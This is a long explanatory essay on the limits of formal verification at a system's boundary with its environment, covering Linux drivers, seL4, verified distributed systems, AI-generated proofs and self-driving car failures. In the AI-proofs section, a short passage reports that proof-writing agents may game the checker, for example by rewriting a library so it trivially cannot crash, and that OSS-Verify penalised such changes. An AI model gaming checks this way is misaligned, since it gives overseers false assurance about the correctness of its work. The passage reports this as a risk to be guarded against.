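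An earlier tool for Linux used hand-written environment models and covered four types of driver out of several hundred. The Moscow group instead generates a model for each driver from patterns that apply to many kinds of driver (Zakharov, Mandrykin and colleagues, 2015). For example, the kernel calls a driver's other routines only after initialisation succeeds, disconnects a device only after detecting it, and reads a file only after opening it. A program fills in these patterns with the matching routines it finds in the driver's source code. The tools found about 150 bugs that kernel developers acknowledged, about 70% of them in error-handling code.

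The group checked about 4,200 modules, the separately loadable parts of Linux that include most drivers, and also examined the false alarms for three rules. Of 195 false alarms, 74 came from an inaccurate environment model, 56 from imprecise analysis by the verifier, and 27 from inaccurate rules. The other 38 occurred because the driver called functions in other modules whose source code the verifier did not have.

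An inaccurate model can also hide bugs. The same team ran its tools on 34 modules with known errors, and the better of two verifiers found 16. It missed 5 of the other 18 because of the environment model and 5 because source code from related modules was missing. The generated models left out some of what the kernel could do, so a module can pass the check and still contain an error.

Zakharov, Novikov and Shchepetkov (2023) describe the successor to these tools in *Klever*. Klever's specifications of the Linux environment run to about 20,000 lines in a special-purpose language, plus 1,500 lines of C. They know a sound way to translate models with several threads into C, but existing verifiers could not handle the result. For most rules, Klever therefore uses a simplified translation that runs everything in sequence and omits some possible interactions.

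They tested Klever on Linux 5.5 and 5.12-rc3, released about 14 months apart. They had tuned the specifications for 5.5 and made no changes for 5.12-rc3.

| | Linux 5.5 | Linux 5.12-rc3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel interface rules: real faults | 30 | 33 |
| Kernel interface rules: false alarms | 55 (65%) | 77 (70%) |
| Memory safety: real faults | 34 | 25 |
| Memory safety: false alarms | 246 (88%) | 253 (91%) |

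For the interface rules, false alarms caused by the environment model rose from 20 to 42, which the authors attribute to drivers calling new kernel functions that Klever did not yet model. Memory safety, which forbids errors such as reading beyond the end of a buffer, needs a more detailed model because it depends on what each kernel function does to the data it receives. *Static verification for memory safety of Linux kernel drivers* (Vasilyev, 2018) reports a similar result for two earlier versions of Linux, with 78 real bugs and 749 false alarms. Imprecise environment models caused 354 of the false alarms, and missing functions from other drivers caused another 197.

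Vasilyev had already restricted the environment to make the analysis manageable. He assumed that the kernel correctly initialises every data structure it passes to a driver, so a pointer from the kernel is valid the first time the driver uses it. With arbitrary pointers, almost any driver could crash in the model. The assumption seems reasonable, but a proof that uses it does not cover mistakes in the kernel.

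The false-alarm rates are much higher than SDV's, but they measure different things. Klever's evaluation used real drivers without planted defects and allowed five minutes of computing time for each check. For the interface rules on Linux 5.5, Klever reported possible errors in only 0.24% of checks, passed 83% and reached no verdict on the rest. The passes are limited evidence that the drivers are correct, because the verifier covered only 38% of the code with the generated models. The approach has still worked well for finding bugs. Kernel developers have acknowledged more than 400 faults that Klever helped to find, and most of the 64 it found in Linux 5.5 appear only after a complicated exchange between the driver and the kernel.

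### The device on the other side

All these tools model the kernel's interface in much more detail than the device's. One reason is that thousands of drivers use the same kernel functions, so one rule about those functions can find errors in many drivers, while a description of a particular network card helps only with the drivers for that card. But the omission is serious. In *Dingo: Taming Device Drivers* (2009), Ryzhyk, Chubb and colleagues classified 498 bugs in 13 Linux drivers and found that 38% were violations of the device's own protocol. Another 39% came from misuse of the operating system's interface or from errors in handling several threads.

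Dingo, their driver framework, addresses the second group. It describes the exchanges between driver and operating system as state machines and delivers events to the driver one at a time. A related project, Termite, also addresses the device. It generates the driver from two formal descriptions that its users supply, one of the device and one of the operating system's interface. This avoids many programming errors, but if a user misreads the device's data sheet and describes the device wrongly, the generated driver will contain the same mistake.

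Recent projects try to prove more about what a driver does. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (Zhao et al., 2025) presents a language for low-level code and uses it to verify a driver for an Ethernet card. Pancake's compiler has been proved correct, which closes the gap SDV leaves between source code and the program that runs. The driver's proof still depends on a description of how the card behaves.

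In *Veld*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) address the Linux kernel's existing interface. They write drivers in Rust, a language whose rules prevent many memory errors, and prove them correct with the verifier Verus. Their prototype covers part of a driver that lets programs read and write certain control registers in Intel processors. They aim to prove that the driver's code meets an abstract specification, including when several threads call it at once.

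The environment in Veld consists of state machines for the kernel and the processors, which can take arbitrary steps. The kernel may call the driver or switch a processor on or off, and the contents of a register may change while the driver is running. This model resembles the free environment of a cache protocol, and it is manageable partly because a register is a simple device. A network card that reads and writes the computer's memory on its own would need a much larger model.

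Some of Veld's assumptions concern other software. Chen and colleagues trust the kernel's memory allocator and assume that no other driver will cancel the registration through which the kernel finds theirs. Linux does not enforce the second assumption, because any driver may call any function that the kernel makes available to drivers. Another driver could therefore invalidate the proof without calling the verified driver.

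## How verified software fails at its boundary

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people assessing the threat judged an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York. The station had picked up its own radar signals reflected from the moon, which had risen, and the designers had not foreseen this.

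Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that a proof that the warning program was correct would not have prevented the false alarm. A program works with a model of the world, and its specification uses the same model. A proof shows that the program and specification agree, which Smith wanted to call "relative consistency" instead of correctness. It does not show whether the model fits the world, and Smith thought that no theory of that relationship existed. Simulation does not show this either, because a simulated world comes from the same kind of model.

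A specification can also fail to state what its author wants. Smith imagines a program that must split a number C into factors A and B, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. After its author rules out 1 as a factor, it returns −1 and −14. Both versions provably meet their specifications. Anyone who runs the program will notice these mistakes, but the radar program would have seemed correct until the moon rose.

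Smith expected modeling to work best in "systematic domains", such as warehouse inventories, where the relevant objects and relationships are clear in advance. Cache protocols and device drivers are close to systematic, because engineers designed both sides of the interface.

### The dispute over Fetzer's article

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification* (1988) that deductive proof suits algorithms, which are logical structures, but not programs, which are causal models of those structures. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform was "not even a theoretical possibility".

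Ten verification researchers protested in a letter to the journal (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989, *Editorial Process Verification*). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware. They added that his argument would count equally against any other way of analysing programs without running them. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra, two founders of the field, had made such promises. Hoare had indeed written that one could in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. Fetzer objected to pursuing verification in the belief that it gives certainty, but he denied having called it useless.

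By then the two sides disagreed mainly about what verification researchers had claimed. Both accepted that a conclusion about a physical machine needs premises that only observation can support. Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter, later took nearly the same position as Smith, writing in a column quoted by egdaylight that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models".

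In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) replies that the argument works only against someone who thinks proof makes testing unnecessary. Physicists also prove theorems about simplified models, and Newton's laws were accurate enough to land people on the moon. Testing has its own weakness, because software can't be judged the way a driver judges an ordinary car after a short trip. Paulson compares it to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

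### Where the assumption belongs

In the 1990s the software engineers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave a formula that shows what a proof about the interface leaves out. With Φ for the specification, as before, it reads

K, Φ ⊢ R

R is the requirement, a condition that people want to hold in the world. Φ states what the system must do at its interface. K is domain knowledge, facts about the world that hold regardless of what the system does. K and Φ together must logically imply R.

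One of Smith's examples fits the formula. Some traffic lights detect waiting vehicles with metal detectors under the road, and bicycles often contain too little metal to trigger them. Suppose R is that everyone who waits eventually gets a green light, and Φ is that the light turns green soon after the detector fires. To get from Φ to R, the designer needs K, the claim that every waiting vehicle fires the detector. Without K, the controller can satisfy Φ while a cyclist waits all night. A designer who knew about the problem could make K true with a more sensitive detector, or change Φ so that the light also turns green at regular intervals and R no longer depends on the detector.

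### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues investigated how often such assumptions fail in practice. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several servers. Each has a machine-checked proof that its implementation keeps the copies consistent in a defined sense.

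The team found 16 bugs. It read the code and specifications and tested the servers with a fuzzer, a program that generates random or hostile conditions. The fuzzer reordered and duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and returned spurious errors from the operating system. The team also checked whether a bug in one system occurred in the others, and whether known bugs from unverified systems occurred in any of them.

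| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, communication | 5 | Chapar applies a duplicated packet twice, so an old value can overwrite a newer one |
| Shim layer, disk | 3 | Verdi erases its old snapshot before the new one is safely on disk, so a crash in between loses data |
| Shim layer, resource limits | 3 | Verdi runs out of stack memory when another server is more than 500,000 requests behind |
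| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification does not require the servers to execute each request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build program reports success after the prover has crashed |

The shim layer connects the verified code to the operating system. The shim layers, specifications and auxiliary tools typically totaled only a few hundred lines, but all 16 bugs arose in them or where they met verified code. The team spent more than eight months looking for bugs, including errors in the protocols themselves, and found no protocol errors.

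The shim-layer bugs have different causes. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers communicate over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose, repeat or reorder packets. The environment model included the network but not these faults, and a model that allowed them would have exposed the bug. Verdi's stack overflow occurred in a function that came from verified code and computed the right result. The proof had no variable for stack memory, so a looser model of the network would not have exposed the overflow.

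Whether the omission in IronFleet's specification was a problem was open to dispute. The team changed seven lines to disable the code that recognises repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers answered that they knew about the omission and that their definition of consistency did not include this guarantee. But a programmer building an application on IronFleet would probably expect the guarantee.

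For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, including ZooKeeper and Cassandra. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols. The proofs seem to have removed the kind of error they covered, although three prototypes are a small sample and the totals are not comparable, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. Testing also takes less effort when bugs are concentrated at the boundary. A toolkit that the team built to test mainly those parts detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

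### CompCert and the compilers without proofs

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers with Csmith, a tool they wrote to generate random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the rest was presumably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

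One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve the meaning of a program. Csmith found six mistranslations in CompCert, all in the front end, which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from the model of the target processor, the PowerPC. An instruction for reserving stack memory has a 16-bit field for the size, but the model did not limit the size, so CompCert could produce a value that did not fit. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected such values, as the developers had assumed it would.

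After about six years of processor time, Yang and colleagues had found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, the part that optimises programs. All the other compilers they tested had bugs there. They did find bugs in CompCert's front end, and its main developer responded by extending the proof to part of the front end.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

The operating-system kernel seL4 has one of the best-known proofs in the field. According to Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, the kernel has 8,700 lines of C and the complete proof development about 200,000 lines. Its developers publish a list of what the proof takes for granted (seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*), which includes the following:

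- About 340 lines of assembly code (in the ARM version) and 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel are correct.
- The hardware works as the model predicts, and the kernel manages the caches correctly.
- No device that writes directly to memory overwrites the kernel. Drivers for such devices need proofs of their own.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the hardware model contains every channel through which information can flow.

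In the third item, the kernel's proof assumes that drivers with direct access to memory behave correctly. A driver's proof makes the same assumption about the kernel. In principle, each proof could establish what the other assumes, provided both use the same description of the interface.

The developers write of the last assumption, "We know this not to be the case." Their conclusion therefore holds only for the channels in the model, which do not include timing.

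The seL4 team continues to test the system. Gerwin Klein, one of its developers, told Paulson that the tests cover code that the proof assumes is correct, unverified configurations, and performance. They also check whether the verified code's interface is what its designers intended.

### Time as a missing variable

A program can learn about another through timing, even when the kernel never lets it read the other's memory. If the two share a cache, the attacker can fill it with its own data, let the victim run, and then time its own loads. Slow loads show which cache lines the victim replaced. If the victim's choice of memory address depended on a secret, the attacker has learned something about the secret. As with the modular exponentiation routine, a specification that describes only returned values does not cover this leak.

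In 2018 researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which showed how much could escape this way. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and executing them early. In one form of the attack:

1. A program checks whether an index lies within an array. The processor guesses that it does and continues before the check has finished.
2. The early instructions read a secret value beyond the end of the array and use it to choose another memory location, which the processor loads into the cache.
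3. The processor discovers the wrong guess and discards the results.
4. The attacker times loads from the possible locations. The fast one reveals the secret.

The discarded instructions don't change the processor's registers or the contents of memory, the variables that programmers and most proofs use to describe a machine. But the cache keeps the line that the processor loaded in step 2, even though discarded instructions have no effect according to the official description of the processor's instructions. A program whose bounds checks had been proved correct could therefore still leak data from outside the array.

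The seL4 proof remained valid because it had excluded timing from the start, as shown in 2013 slides from NICTA, the Australian research centre behind the kernel. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes mechanisms to prevent timing channels between separate parts of a system, and work to formalise the mechanisms' correctness. Proving them correct requires a hardware model that includes the shared state on which timing depends, so someone must first identify that state.

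### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, proof took so much effort that most software went unverified. The seL4 engineers spent about ten times as much effort on proof as on design and implementation, according to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026). Donaldson regards the leading AI models of late 2025 as a step change. Several models proved four general properties of a function in a data decompressor for ImperialViolet, using about 20 minutes and a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. Proofs have also become much longer. Anthropic's machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long.

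Verifying large systems with AI can still be expensive. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving the 70,000 to 140,000 goals in seL4 would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million, using an AI agent that averages $12.60 per problem. Costs vary widely between agents and problems. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) reports averages of $0.36 and $1.03 per goal on two sets of benchmark programs. Neither approach requires trusting the AI, because a conventional program checks each step of the finished proof.

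The bugs found so far in AI-verified software resemble the earlier ones. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, in the programming language and proof assistant Lean. One of their main theorems is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any input below one gigabyte. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how a programmer removed the theorems and documentation, then had Anthropic's Claude attack the code. The programmer removed them so that evidence of the verification would not lead Claude to give up.

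After more than 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere. The first was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no proofs and didn't check the file sizes listed in an archive. A 156-byte archive with a listed size of several exabytes could crash the program when it tried to reserve that much memory. The second bug was in Lean's runtime, which adds 24 bytes to each requested array size. If the requested size is near the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps round to a small number, so the runtime reserves too small a buffer and the program writes past its end. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and any Lean proof about a running program assumes that the runtime is correct.

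The theorem is also weaker than it may sound, because it would hold even for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged. Lean (2026) reports that the converted program also passed the library's test suite, which is better evidence that it does what zlib users expect.

The OSS-Verify project of Anthropic and the company Theorem applied AI proofs to existing software on a much larger scale. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-QED* that it covered 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries, with proofs typically 600,000 lines long, and found hundreds of bugs. Instead of writing specifications, the project used the libraries' fuzz harnesses, which are short programs that developers had written to feed random data to the code. The theorem is that the harness does not crash on any input below 64 megabytes.

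A harness usually calls a library's functions in one fixed order, and Lim and colleagues built a small library to show how this can miss bugs. Its harness opens a data stream, reads once and closes it, and the library is safe for that sequence. But the read function limits each request to the total size of the stream instead of the part that remains. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read goes 16 bytes past the end. Reading repeatedly is normal use, so the proof covers a narrower environment than the real one. SDV's longer harness for Windows drivers had the same weakness.

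Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that try every legal sequence of calls, and they have published harnesses for 29 libraries. AI agents extract the rules for legal use from each library's code and documentation, and the researchers then check the harnesses by hand. The resulting theorems are harder to prove because the sequences can be arbitrarily long. When proofs take little effort to produce, engineers can choose a loose environment model even if it requires a much longer argument.

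It also puts more pressure on the checker, because an agent rewarded for finished proofs may find ways to satisfy the checker without doing the intended work. OSS-Verify therefore penalised changes to the libraries, to discourage agents from rewriting a program so that it trivially could not crash. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a gap in Lean's tools. For one unusual input, a text function returned an empty string according to its logical definition but the whole string when compiled. Combining the two results gave a contradiction, from which Lean would accept a proof of anything. This worked only in proofs that relied on the compiler, which Lean discloses when a user asks for a proof's axioms. Lean's core checker was sound, and Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

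Checking whether a theorem expresses what people want has not become easier to the same degree. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that verification pipelines test a program against its specification but can do little to check that the specification matches the program's purpose. AI can help write a specification where documentation or existing code records what the program is meant to do, as is the case for most libraries.

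Making proof easier could eliminate only some of seL4's published assumptions. Its developers believe they could in theory verify the remaining assembly and start-up code, and they have already verified an earlier version of the start-up code. The code to be verified is known in both cases, so AI may well make that work practical. However, the developers leave timing channels to empirical work, because the processor has to be measured before anyone can model it.

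## Why the surroundings of an autonomous system resist specification

The seL4 developers could list their proof's assumptions because engineers had designed almost everything that touches the kernel. Nobody can write such a list for a car in city traffic, because all three conditions for a well-defined interface fail. Engineers cannot name every relevant variable, the street affects the car in ways its sensors do not register, and a useful proof is not possible with a model that puts no limits on how other road users behave.

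### Unknown parameters, dynamics and variables

Seshia distinguishes uncertainty about an environment's parameters, its dynamics and its variables. Uncertainty about parameters is the easiest to deal with, because the engineer knows the relevant variables and the equations that govern them, and is missing only some of the numbers. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 24 to 48 metres to stop, depending on the road surface. The equation for stopping distance is the same on every surface, so an engineer can measure the friction or prove the property for the whole range of friction values.

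If the dynamics are uncertain, the engineer knows the variables but not how they will change. A cyclist ahead has a position and a speed, but no equation predicts whether the cyclist will turn. The designer of a cache protocol can't predict what a program will do either, but doesn't need to, because a correct protocol works with any program.

The hardest case is uncertainty about the variables themselves. An engineer who does not know everything that is present, or which of its features matter, cannot leave the unknown variables free in the model.

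A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 shows how easily a specification can omit a relevant condition. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. But a car sometimes requests a confirmation check before it proceeds. This had worked in smaller outages, but with nearly a third of the city without power, so many cars made requests at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A model of one car at one dark junction would not include the number of other cars waiting for an answer.

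### Sensors as the interface

A self-driving car senses the street with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In Seshia's treatment, a sensor model maps each state of the environment to the set of readings the sensors might return. One state can produce many readings because of noise, and many states can produce the same reading because of occlusion. If the sensors return the same readings whether or not a child is behind a parked van, the car has to behave identically in both cases, so a proof must cover both.

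A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 had a similar layout. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a nine-year-old got out of a car in a queue near a school and crossed quickly between it and the car in front. A driverless Waymo coming the other way at 17 mph braked but hit the child, who reported minor injuries. The account does not determine the cause.

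Since a car cannot keep its distance from objects it does not know about, Seshia suggests a weaker specification. The car must avoid every object its sensors currently detect, for a short period such as the time it needs to stop. This implies the original property only if the sensors detect everything that could reach the car within that period. Seshia's example meets this condition because he assumes a perfect lidar that covers the whole scene. If the sensors cannot detect a child behind a row of parked cars, the weaker property can hold until the child steps out.

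Some influences bypass the sensors. Ice changes how well the brakes work, and the car may detect this only when it brakes. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) also mentions worn-out or damaged parts and interference between sensors. A model of the street would have to include all of these, even though some are inside the car.

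### Why "pedestrian" has no formal definition

The perception component turns sensor data into estimates of what is on the road. An obvious specification is that it should report a pedestrian exactly when one is in view. To check this, a verifier would need a formula that is true of images containing a pedestrian and false of all others, and nobody has such a formula.

Defining "pedestrian" is difficult even in words. The definition would have to specify whether someone on a kick scooter or lying in the road counts, and it would have to exclude a photograph of a person on the back of a bus. Replacing a neural network that detects pedestrians with conventional code would not help, because the code would need the same definition.

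Developers use labelled images instead of a formal specification, but the labels give the right answer only for the images in the collection. Researchers can also prove narrower properties, such as that tiny changes to a particular image never change the network's answer, but such a proof does not show that the original answer was right.

Another option is to specify the behaviour of the whole car, for instance that it must keep a minimum distance from any object, and work out from that what the perception component has to get right. The car can then avoid a stationary object without a definition of a pedestrian. If the object is moving, however, the car has to predict its path, and the prediction usually depends on what the object is.

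### Collision avoidance as a game

One can treat collision avoidance as a game in which the controller moves the car and the environment moves everything else. The environment wins if anything touches the car. If other cars may move arbitrarily, the environment can always win, because one of them can drive into the controller's car even when it is parked.

Driving away does not help either. Suppose the car is in a one-lane street lined with parked vehicles, with one car ahead and another behind, and the two gaps total 60 metres. The car ahead reverses at 10 m/s and the car behind advances at 10 m/s. Moving forwards or backwards only transfers space from one gap to the other, so the total shrinks by 20 metres every second and a collision follows within three seconds, whatever the controller does.

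The verifier would therefore reject every controller, good or bad. Its counterexamples are not spurious in the strict sense, since two drivers could do this, but they don't reveal anything the engineer could repair.

The trade-off can be stated exactly. Let R be everything the real street can do, including how people respond to the car. Let B be everything the environment model allows, and W(C) everything against which controller C satisfies the specification. The verifier accepts C if B lies within W(C), and its answer applies to the real street if R lies within B. A proof that covers the real street therefore needs

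R ⊆ B ⊆ W(C)

Adding behaviours to B makes it easier to cover R, but it can change a verdict only from acceptance to rejection. Some of these rejections are false alarms, caused by behaviours that are in B but not in R. Removing behaviours can change a verdict only from rejection to acceptance, and may leave part of R uncovered.

For a cache protocol, B can include every sequence of requests, and a correct protocol still passes. On a street, R contains collisions that no controller can avoid, because people sometimes drive into stationary cars. R then does not fit within W(C) for any controller, so no choice of B can satisfy both conditions. The engineer has to either exclude some real behaviour, for example by assuming that other drivers follow certain traffic rules, or weaken the specification so that W(C) becomes larger.

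A simple calculation shows how much an assumption can matter. Suppose a car passes a pedestrian who is standing one metre from its path. It has no room to swerve, and it brakes at 8 m/s² after a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. The specification is weaker than before and requires only that the car is not moving when it touches anyone. If the car always brakes when the pedestrian steps out, it must stop before the pedestrian has covered the metre. This gives the following speed limits:

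| Fastest pedestrian the model allows | Time to cover one metre | Highest speed with a proof |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (running) | 0.2 s | 0 km/h |
| 2 m/s (jogging) | 0.5 s | 9 km/h |
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 0.67 s | 13 km/h |
| 1 m/s (strolling) | 1 s | 23 km/h |
| Stays on the kerb | never | no limit |

At 23 km/h, the proof covers only people who walk slowly into the road. If the model includes a running child, the car is not allowed to pass at any speed. Luckcuck and colleagues describe the same tension in robotics, where safety restrictions can make a system unusable.

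### People who react to the car

A model of human drivers has to describe how they respond to the autonomous car. If the model allows them to close every gap when the car tries to join a busy lane, no controller can be guaranteed ever to merge. But if they always give way in the model, the verifier may accept a controller that forces its way in. Real drivers sometimes close the gap and sometimes give way, and they may give way less often once they learn that a robotaxi always stops.

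Engineers can write a model of human behaviour by hand or fit it to data. Hand-written models miss much of the variation between people, while fitted models depend on the quality of the data and the features their designers chose. Recorded traffic also shows only how people responded to the vehicles on the road at the time, so a new controller may provoke responses that the recordings do not contain. Luckcuck and colleagues left detailed models of human behaviour out of their survey because they considered such models beyond what formal methods could then handle.

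### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel. The NTSB reconstructed how the software had classified the woman and what path it had predicted for her:

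| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the next lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
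| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the classification lasted, the software based its prediction on a typical goal for that kind of object, which for a vehicle or bicycle was to follow its lane. Neither prediction matched a person walking across the road. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

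The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision, and it could have stopped in less than 50 metres within the software's braking limits. The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the car could not avoid a collision within the braking limits. The software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

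Uber relied on the operator to take over in such cases, but she was looking at a phone that was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. The NTSB considered such inattention a typical effect of monitoring automation, which means that the car's usual competence made Uber's assumption about the operator less likely to hold.

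A proof that assumed pedestrians cross only at crosswalks would have been valid, but it would not have covered this street. Still, the crash is weak evidence that engineers cannot list the relevant variables. Jaywalking is common, and signs near the site told people not to cross there, so Uber's engineers could have accounted for it. After the crash, they changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

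### Waymo and freeway construction zones

More recent failures involve driverless cars with far more experience on the road. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, reports that Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times in April 2026. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The filing attributes the Bay Area incidents to failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

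Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it might be in one. All the driverless cars had it by 29 June, but in November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars had entered an active closure on Highway 101, and that the department cited repeated incursions despite Waymo's corrective measures.

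Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed two more recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One again concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

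Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents and says that its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do. The incidents do not refute that statistical claim, but they show why a list of variables is not enough to specify a car's surroundings. Any engineer would list construction zones among road hazards, yet "construction zone" is as hard to define as "pedestrian". Signs at a ramp, cones beside a lane and an officer's gestures can all mean that a road is closed, and a fix for some closures may not work for others.

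### Simpler robots and controlled sites

The difficulty is much smaller where someone controls the surroundings. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a 2024 workshop, describes 11 case studies, most of them far from city traffic. In one, a robot hands a person a table leg during assembly. It should let go only if the person's gaze, hand position and hand pressure are all correct. The list of variables is short, and the task gives the person a reason to cooperate.

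The other cases include several with a similarly narrow focus:

| System | Surroundings | What researchers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Household assistant | A test house with its own sensors | The rules by which the robot chooses its actions |
| Overhead robot | A simulated warehouse | Its distance from a human worker, during operation |
| Inspection drone | Underground mines without GPS | Returning and landing safely after a failure |
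| Gripper for space debris | A simulation and a physical test rig | 20 requirements on grasping, force and collisions |

Such results are evidence that autonomy alone does not prevent formal verification. Luckcuck and colleagues also describe a proof by Mitsch and colleagues that a ground robot avoids both stationary and moving obstacles. The theorem prover carried out 85% of the steps automatically. A later version allowed for imperfect sensors and added runtime monitors, which check during operation whether the real world still matches the model.

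Simple environment models can also be more informative than they look. In one study that Luckcuck and colleagues cite, a crude simulation reproduced 32 of 33 bugs that had appeared in a robot's field tests. But the researchers already knew about these bugs, and finding them in simulation without the field tests might have been much harder.

Companies try to gain some benefits of a controlled site by declaring an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to operate. Uber's test cars could drive themselves only on routes the company had mapped, and its rules limited them to 45 mph and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. The Tempe crash happened within those limits. A company can choose its roads and weather, but it cannot control who walks onto a public street the way a factory can control access with a fence.

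Narrowing the domain still helps with hazards that a company can predict. In April 2026 a Waymo car without passengers detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo's interim remedy of keeping cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This remedy requires a forecast of where the water will be, but not a complete model of how a car behaves in it.

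### What researchers manage to verify

In their 2019 survey, Luckcuck and colleagues found that researchers had paid only limited attention to modelling a robot's physical environment. Of the 156 papers they examined, 63 fell within their scope, and these were published between 2007 and 2018. Thirty-two used model checking, three used theorem proving and three used runtime monitoring. Model checking was popular partly because it is automatic and easy to explain to people outside the field. It could still require a lot of memory, and one group needed about 10 gigabytes to check each safety property of a household robot.

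Some of these researchers ignored the environment, and others assumed that it was static and that they knew its layout in advance. A third group assumed that some component would convert sensor data into true-or-false facts, such as whether an obstacle is ahead, and verified the decisions based on those facts. Their proofs do not cover perception, so they would not reveal a mistake like the one in Tempe, where the decisions were based on wrong classifications.

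Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024), in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, point out that a car manufacturer buys components from competing suppliers, who may not reveal how the components work. They propose that each supplier state what its component needs from the rest of the car and what it guarantees in return. Engineers could then verify the combination without knowing the components' internal workings. They acknowledge that accurate assumptions are hard to guarantee in practice, and that perception is hard to specify precisely with formal methods.

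Their experimental car also receives data from cameras on poles in a district of Modena, which detect pedestrians and cyclists and predict their movements. These cameras could reveal a child hidden from the car behind a parked van. Using them also makes the wireless network and the city's software part of the car's interface, so a proof would need assumptions about both.

Farrell and colleagues still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved. The space-debris project shows that even a narrow task can be difficult. Its runtime monitors detected faults that the researchers deliberately introduced, but some requirements that appeared to hold in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

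## Deriving the conditions under which a system is safe

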